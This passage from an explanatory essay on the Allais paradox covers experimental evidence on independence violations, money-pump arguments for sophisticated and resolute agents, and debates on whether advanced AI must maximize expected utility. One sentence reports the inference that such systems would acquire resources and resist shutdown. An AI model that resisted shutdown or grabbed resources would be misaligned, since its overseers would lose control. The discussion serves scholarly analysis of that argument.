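| | Share of group | Gap in first pair | Choose A | Gap in second pair | Choose C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour A and C | 60% | 2 | 88% | 0.5 | 62% |
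| Favour B and D | 40% | 4 | 2% | 1 | 27% |
| Whole group | 100% | | 54% | | 48% |

Most people choose A in the first pair and D in the second, although nobody's preferences change. In the first pair, the minority who prefer B almost never choose A by mistake, so A wins only narrowly. In the second pair, both groups make more mistakes, and the majority loses its lead because its preference was weaker to begin with. McGranaghan and colleagues make the same point in general terms.

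With logistic noise, such a mixture can explain a narrow switch like the one in the table, but not the classic result. When r = 0.25, each person's probability of choosing C is at least 70% of their probability of choosing A, so the share of any group choosing C should also be at least 70% of the share choosing A. In Kahneman and Tversky's data, 80% chose A, so at least 56% should have chosen C, but only 35% did.

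Looser assumptions about noise can reconcile the effects with expected utility theory. McGranaghan and colleagues consider a group of expected utility maximizers whose noise can take any form, as long as nobody chooses the lottery they like less more than half the time. If 80% of such a group choose A, the share choosing C could be as low as 30%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid respond that allowing this much noise makes the theory almost impossible to refute. When they simulated noisy prospect theory agents, the loose standard rejected expected utility theory in 3 of 10,000 samples, while the strong test rejected it in 9,727. Group shares can't distinguish the two explanations without an assumption about noise, and the conclusion depends mostly on that assumption.

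### Repeating each choice

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues avoid the problem of mixed groups by testing each person separately. Their Zurich students made 198 choices, with at least two other choices between any two repetitions of the same pair, and the computer recorded how long each choice took.

The method relies on the finding that people decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. Suppose someone chooses A six times, slowly, and B five times, quickly. A has the majority, but the quick choices suggest that B sometimes seemed far better, so it isn't clear which lottery the person prefers on the whole. The researchers therefore infer a preference for A only if

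P(A) × F_A(t) ≥ P(B) × F_B(t) for every time t

where F_A(t) is the share of the person's A choices made within t seconds, and F_B(t) is the same for B. In other words, A must be level or ahead whatever the time limit, and strictly ahead for at least one. If this holds, every model in a very broad class that fits the data gives A the higher utility. The models can have any utility function and any noise that averages zero. If it fails, the researchers draw no conclusion. One student chose the riskier lottery in 6 of 11 repetitions of a second pair, but failed the condition and so did not count as preferring it.

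The condition revealed a preference in 89% of cases. The table shows the share of students who preferred the riskier lottery, counting only those whose preferences were clear in both pairs.

| Set | First pair, in Swiss francs | r | Prefer riskier, first pair | Prefer riskier, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ratio I | 16 for sure, or 80% chance of 21 | 0.25 | 9% | 61% |
| Common ratio II | 19 for sure, or 72% chance of 27 | 0.25 | 12% | 65% |
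| Common ratio III | 11 for sure, or 85% chance of 14 | 0.20 | 14% | 52% |
| Common consequence IV | 17 for sure, or 15% chance of 23 and 80% chance of 17 | 0.20 | 37% | 52% |
| Common consequence V | 26 for sure, or 12% chance of 31 and 86% chance of 26 | 0.14 | 33% | 31% |
| Common consequence VI | 12 for sure, or 10% chance of 18 and 85% chance of 12 | 0.15 | 34% | 53% |

Every difference is statistically significant except the one in set V, where the ordinary choice shares showed no effect either. In set I, 57 of 94 students preferred D and 8 preferred B, so at least 49 students, or 43% of everyone who took part, must have switched from A to D.

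Alós-Ferrer and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that noise cannot explain these switches. Their theorem concerns a person's true choice frequencies and response times, which eleven repetitions estimate only roughly. The expected utility maximizer from the start of this section, who chooses C 59% of the time, would still have about a 28% chance of choosing D in most of eleven repetitions. The response-time condition would rule out some of these cases, but probably not all. Even so, 28% is far below what happened in sets I and II. The common consequence differences are smaller, but simple additive noise should not produce any difference there.

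The Zurich result is therefore the best evidence that many people really have the preferences Allais described. It is also compatible with the 2024 valuations, as the Zurich paper says. All three of the Zurich study's common ratio sets have r of 0.25 or less and p above 0.7, the region where the 2024 participants also tended to show the effect.

### Three linked problems

The disagreement so far is partly about which values of p and r to test. In the 2026 experiment, McGranaghan and colleagues tested most of the range. They recruited 2,102 people online and used 20 combinations, with p from 0.3 to 0.9 and r from 0.1 to 0.8. For each combination, a participant stated the high prize H that would make B as good as A, B′ as good as A, and D as good as C. Independence requires all three answers to be the same. As in Weber's valuation task, a higher answer indicates more caution.

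With p = 0.5, r = 0.2 and a middle prize of 15 dollars, the average answers were:

- B as good as A: 38 dollars
- B′ as good as A: 29 dollars
- D as good as C: 33 dollars

People were more cautious in the first choice than in the last (38 against 33), which is a common ratio preference. But they were less cautious about B′ than about D (29 against 33), which is the reverse of the common consequence preference. The third comparison is the test of mixtures from the first section. B′ is an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B. If H is 38, A and B are equally good, so B′ should be as good as both. But 29 dollars was enough to make B′ as good as A, so at 38 people would prefer B′ to either A or B.

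This combination of preferences appeared across much of the range. The common ratio preference depended mainly on r, and was strongest when r was small and gone when r was 0.5 or 0.8. The common consequence preference depended mainly on p, and went from slightly positive at high p to strongly reversed at low p. The preference for mixtures grew as either p or r fell. Near the classic parameters, where p is high and r is low, both standard effects appeared and the preference for mixtures almost vanished, so researchers who used only those parameters would have missed that preference.

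Ordinary choices showed the same pattern. The researchers had used pilot data to select prizes so that noise would push the results up about as often as down. The Zurich results fit this pattern less well, since the common consequence effect was missing in set V, where p is about 0.86, and present in set VI, where p is 0.67.

These averages contradict expected utility theory and are nearly as hard for its rivals to explain. With its usual parameters, each leading alternative predicts both standard effects everywhere. Most also predict that people dislike mixtures or are indifferent to them. Prospect theory allows a liking for mixtures at some values of p and r, but neither of its versions allows this together with a common ratio preference and a reversed common consequence preference. A more flexible probability weighting curve did not make the theory fit the data well.

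However, the averages describe few individuals. The combination that dominates them was the most common single pattern but accounted for only 14.6% of responses. Another 21.0% showed both standard preferences. Because participants answered some questions twice, the researchers could estimate how much of the variation was noise. Lasting differences between people accounted for only about 31% of the variation in the common ratio and common consequence measures, and 25% for mixtures, with noise accounting for the rest.

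McGranaghan and colleagues also took the earlier experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues had collected and grouped them by parameters. The figures below are the share choosing A and then D minus the share making the reverse switch, averaged across experiments weighted by size.

| Earlier experiments | At the classic p and r | At other values |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio | +30 points (48 experiments) | +19 points (95) |
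| Common consequence | +17 points (34 experiments) | −3 points (47) |

The common ratio effect is smaller but still present when the values differ from Kahneman and Tversky's, while the common consequence effect disappears when they differ from Allais's. These results come from single choices, so they could be due to noise, but the way they vary with p and r matches the pattern in the valuations.

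To explain why people like mixtures, the researchers suggest that people care about "upside potential". In their model, the value of a lottery is its expected utility plus a second term, the total chance of winning anything multiplied by the expected value the person places on the winnings. B′ scores high on both parts of this term because it nearly always pays something and might pay a lot. The model also produces the common ratio effect, because multiplying the winning probabilities by r multiplies expected utility by r but multiplies the second term, which makes people cautious, by r². The researchers devised the model after seeing the results and present it as a first attempt. It does not easily explain some older findings, including common ratio effects between lotteries with equal average payoffs, which it can reproduce only if the utility of money rises faster as the sums grow.

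## Whether violating independence makes an agent exploitable

Even if many people really do have the preferences Allais described, those preferences may be bad for them. A dominated strategy is a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. A money pump is a sequence of offers that leads an agent, acting on its own preferences, into a dominated strategy. The coherence argument uses money pumps to predict what advanced AI will be like:

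1. An agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximize expected utility.

The argument is appealing because it assumes only that a future system will be competent and needs no details about how it will work. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces it to the AI researchers Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. People who accept it often infer that such systems will acquire resources and resist shutdown.

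### A switch and two pennies

*The Allais Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a money pump for an agent that prefers A to B and D to C. A is $24,000 for sure, and B is a 33/34 chance of $27,000. C is a 34% chance of playing A, which gives a 34% chance of $24,000. D is a 34% chance of playing B, which gives a 33% chance of $27,000. This is a common ratio problem with r = 0.34. The agent would pay a penny to swap B for A, or C for D.

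A switch determines which lottery an agent will receive, and it starts at lottery A. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and if it shows more than 34, the game ends with no prize. Otherwise, the agent receives the selected lottery at 12:05. The agent can change the switch for a penny, either before noon or between the roll and 12:05.

Before noon, the setting decides between C and D, so the agent wants it at B. After a roll of 34 or less, the setting decides between A and B, so the agent wants it at A. What the agent does about this change depends on how it plans. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reviews three ways of planning that economists have studied.

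A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one. It pays a penny to set the switch to B and, if the game continues, another penny to set it back, so it ends up two pennies poorer with the switch where it started. If the game ends at noon, it has paid a penny for a setting that had no effect. Either way, it would have been better off leaving the switch alone.

A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. It knows that it would set the switch back to A after the roll, so it won't pay for B beforehand. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made this point.

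A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it. It pays one penny to set the switch to B and leaves it there, even though it would choose A if it faced the choice afresh at 12:05. It gets D for a penny, which it prefers to getting C for free.

So Yudkowsky's pump works only on the myopic agent.

### A pump for agents that look ahead

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a pump that exploits the sophisticated agent. In the corresponding version of the same game, the switch starts at B, and the agent can change it to A for free after the roll. Before noon, the agent can pay a penny to lock the switch at B.

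The sophisticated agent predicts that it will switch to A if it gets the chance. It therefore sees the offer as a choice between C for free and D for a penny, and pays the penny. But it could have had D for free by declining the lock and then not switching. Whatever the dice show, it ends up a penny worse off than under that plan.

| Agent | Switch starts at A, each change costs a penny | Switch starts at B, locking it costs a penny |
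|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Pays to change to B, then pays to change back | Does not pay, later changes to A |
| Sophisticated | Leaves the switch at A | Pays to lock in a setting it could have kept for free |
| Resolute | Pays once and stays with B | Leaves the switch at B and pays nothing |

The loss can be much larger than a penny. Suppose the fee comes out of the winnings and the agent follows prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, which predict A over B and D over C here. The agent would give up as much as $2,500 of the $27,000 to lock the switch.

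This pump relies on the agent's preference between A and B, which is not one of the choices in Allais's common consequence problem. Gustafsson has another pump that needs only the two preferences from that problem, A over B′ and D over C. A fair coin decides whether the agent gets C or B′. After the toss, the agent may pay a dollar to exchange C for D, or B′ for A, and it will want to do so either way. But with Allais's original prizes, a coin toss between D and A gives the same overall chances as one between C and B′: 5% for 5 million, 50% for 1 million and 45% for nothing. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will pay a dollar without changing its overall chances, so it pays 50 cents before the toss to have the later offers withdrawn, although it could have refused every offer for free.

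### Choices that depend on past risks

The resolute agent escapes all of these pumps. Before anything happens, it compares the overall lotteries that its possible plans would produce, chooses a plan, and then carries it out. If its preferences respect dominance, it never chooses a dominated plan, because the dominating plan ranks higher. This works for any finite sequence of offers the agent knows about in advance, and it does not require independence. Respect for dominance was one of Allais's conditions for rationality, and the 1992 version of prospect theory also satisfies it.

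The usual objection is that the resolute agent lets its choices depend on risks that are already past. At 12:05, it faces a choice between 24,000 dollars for sure and a 33/34 chance of 27,000. If someone had offered it that choice on its own, it would have taken the sure sum. It takes the gamble only because it might have won nothing five minutes earlier.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used this intuition to argue for independence in 1968. In the example that Lotito describes, an urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you receive some prize Q. If you draw a white one, you choose between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Raiffa asked whether your choice after drawing a white ball would depend on Q, and whether you would choose differently if you had to announce your choice before the draw. Most people want to say no to both. But if Q is $1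 million, the announcement is a choice between A and B′, and if Q is nothing, it is a choice between C and D. Anyone who answers no to both questions therefore has to choose A and C, or B′ and D.

The economist Peter Hammond generalized this in the 1980s. He showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and its choices depend only on what can still happen.

Mark Machina, another economist, rejected the second condition in 1989. He argued that an agent whose preferences violate independence should not treat a past risk as irrelevant, because having borne it still affects how the agent values what remains. At 12:05, such an agent still evaluates the gamble as part of a lottery that had a 66% chance of paying nothing, so it still prefers B. In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen described a resolute agent, which may prefer A at 12:05 but still chooses B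 because it treats its original evaluation as settling the matter.

Gustafsson objects to both kinds of answer. If the agent prefers A at 12:05, all things considered, choosing B is irrational, because the plan no longer serves its ends. If its preferences have changed and it now wants B, it escaped the pump only by giving up the preferences that exposed it to the pump, which suggests that something was wrong with them. And if it cares about the past for its own sake, it is committing the sunk cost fallacy, like someone who sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket.

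The sunk cost objection to Machina seems too hasty. Someone who finishes a bad film because they paid for the ticket has usually misunderstood what they stand to gain, whereas Machina's agent knows what it can still win and has an unusual preference about it. The two sides disagree largely about whether that preference is irrational.

Who is right matters less for the coherence argument, because Gustafsson's objections are about whether resolute choice is rational, while the argument's second premise is about whether an agent loses things it values. A resolute agent might be irrational by Gustafsson's standards and still never lose money to a money pump. To rule out such an agent, the coherence argument needs the further premise that advanced AI systems will ignore past risks, and avoiding dominated strategies does not imply that.

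Resolute choice requires being able to stick to a plan. In an example of Hammond's, someone would most like to try an addictive drug and then stop, but knows that they would want to continue once addicted. The myopic person becomes an addict, and the sophisticated person never starts. The resolute person takes the drug and stops as planned, but this would be bad advice for most people because they may not be able to stop.

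### What people do in staged problems

Economists have tested which of these agents people resemble. Anyone who shows the common ratio effect must violate at least one of a few principles about choices made in stages. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested four such principles with real money. They found that people violated timing independence, the principle that people choose the same way whether they commit before a chance event or decide after it. They found little evidence that later choices depended on past risks.

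Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, tested more directly whether choices depend on past risks. Of their 377 participants, 48 chose between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14. The others first had to survive a 75% risk of leaving with nothing from the task, either in one step or spread over six, and 96 of them reached the same choice. If people behaved as Machina suggested, those who had survived a risk would have gambled more often, but 50% of them took the gamble, compared with 56% of those who had faced no earlier risk, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 4 of the 144 people who made the choice mentioned the past when they explained it.

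Many of the participants did not maximize expected utility, so being resolute could have changed their choices. In hypothetical questions afterwards, 53% preferred an 80% chance of £12 to a sure £8, while 88% preferred a 4% chance of £12 to a 5% chance of £8. With about 50 choices in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect of past risk, but probably not one as large as this 35-point difference.

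People therefore seem to treat past risks as irrelevant while still violating independence, the combination the pumps exploit. But they may be harder to pump than their answers to Allais's questions suggest. Yudkowsky's game unfolds in stages, and in Conlisk's experiment, presenting the lotteries in stages removed the usual bias towards choosing A and then D. Someone who chooses D from a plain list, but not when it is presented as a chance of playing B, would never pay the first penny. That person violates the tacit assumption that a staged lottery is equivalent to a single one. A later experiment, *When Allais meets Ulysses*, found that violations of this assumption depend heavily on how large the probabilities are.

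### Whether a theorem supports the argument

Defenders of the coherence argument often say that theorems establish its first premise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that there is no such theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the four axioms to expected utility, but it is not about dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments are, but they rely on substantive assumptions about how agents choose, such as that agents ignore the past.

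Thornley also points out that the money pumps for independence depend on other axioms. A 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green assumes all of the axioms except independence. Gustafsson's full argument assumes completeness, so it cannot show that an advanced AI will satisfy independence if the AI might be unable to rank some pairs of lotteries.

This is a good objection to the general argument, but it does not protect an agent with Allais's preferences. The representation theorem needs the strong form of independence, which requires an agent who prefers X to Y to also prefer the mixture with X to the corresponding mixture with Y. Gustafsson needs completeness to defend this form. He uses the pump with the lock to defend only a weaker form, which forbids the opposite preference between the mixtures, and he does not assume completeness there. The common ratio effect is such an opposite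 preference, so the pump applies whether or not the agent's other preferences are complete.

Most replies to Thornley concern completeness. Yudkowsky argued that if an agent has no preference between two options, an exploiter can swap one for the other in whichever direction completes a money pump. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming, this rule blocks every money pump that relies on incomplete preferences, without making the agent act against its preferences.

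Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted Thornley's correction but thought the mistake was harmless, because a theorem does link dominated strategies to expected utility for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley replied that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the coherence argument was supposed to prove. Other critics argued that an agent following Thornley's rule gradually fills in its missing preferences and so ends up behaving much like an expected utility maximizer.

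Thornley's rule also makes later choices depend on options that are no longer available. Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind for much the same reason that he rejects resolute choice. But the rule is less demanding than resolute choice, because it only settles choices where the agent has no preference. It therefore cannot help the sophisticated agent in the switch game, because that agent strictly prefers A at 12:05.

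### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

Bales accepts that violating independence makes an agent exploitable, but doubts the second premise, that advanced AI will avoid being exploitable. Immunity to a money pump is useful only if somebody is likely to run one, and that person would have to know the agent's preferences and be able to make the right offers. An exploiter who can't use a money pump can still lie, make threats or trade on better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against any of these.

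Immunity also has drawbacks. Developers could instead put the effort into improving the system's other abilities, such as reasoning about financial markets. Satisfying the axioms over every possible choice may also be computationally intractable, though a system could approximate it. Bales adds that companies survive fierce competition even though their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. He concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits.

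This is a convincing argument against perfect coherence, but it is less convincing when applied to large, simple inconsistencies that many people could find. An AI system that made millions of trades, with copies whose behaviour anyone could study, would give exploiters much better opportunities than a single person does. Bales allows for this with a weaker version of the premise, according to which exploitability will push AI systems towards expected utility maximization, especially in situations that they often face and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

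AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter. For an agent to make itself coherent, it has to be able to notice the inconsistency and change its own preferences. The likely losses also have to be large enough to be worth dealing with, and the agent has to respond to them by wanting to become coherent. The makers of a system could also change it.

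Even strong pressure against exploitation would not necessarily make an agent satisfy independence. A sophisticated agent that keeps paying to lock switches could stop either by changing its preferences or by becoming resolute. Which is easier depends on how the agent works. Resoluteness might be easier for a software system that can store a plan and execute it exactly than it is for people. Such a system would still show the common ratio effect when observed making isolated choices one at a time.

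People are the best available test of how strong the pressure is. They can plan, do mathematics and build institutions, yet they violate independence, so general competence does not require expected utility maximization. In another post, AI Impacts notes that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture have not made humans coherent, and gives the Allais paradox as an example. But this evidence is limited. Offers like Yudkowsky's almost never occur outside philosophy, so hardly anyone has been exploited for violating independence, and people cannot easily rewrite their preferences anyway.

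The human data are less informative about whether violations become rarer as capability grows. The Chicago traders showed no bias towards choosing A and then D, and reasoning models satisfy the axioms more often than models that answer immediately, although the questions were easy. But Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because an agent with more complicated preferences has more ways to be inconsistent. If so, greater intelligence could make violations more common for a while, even if it eventually enabled an agent to remove them.
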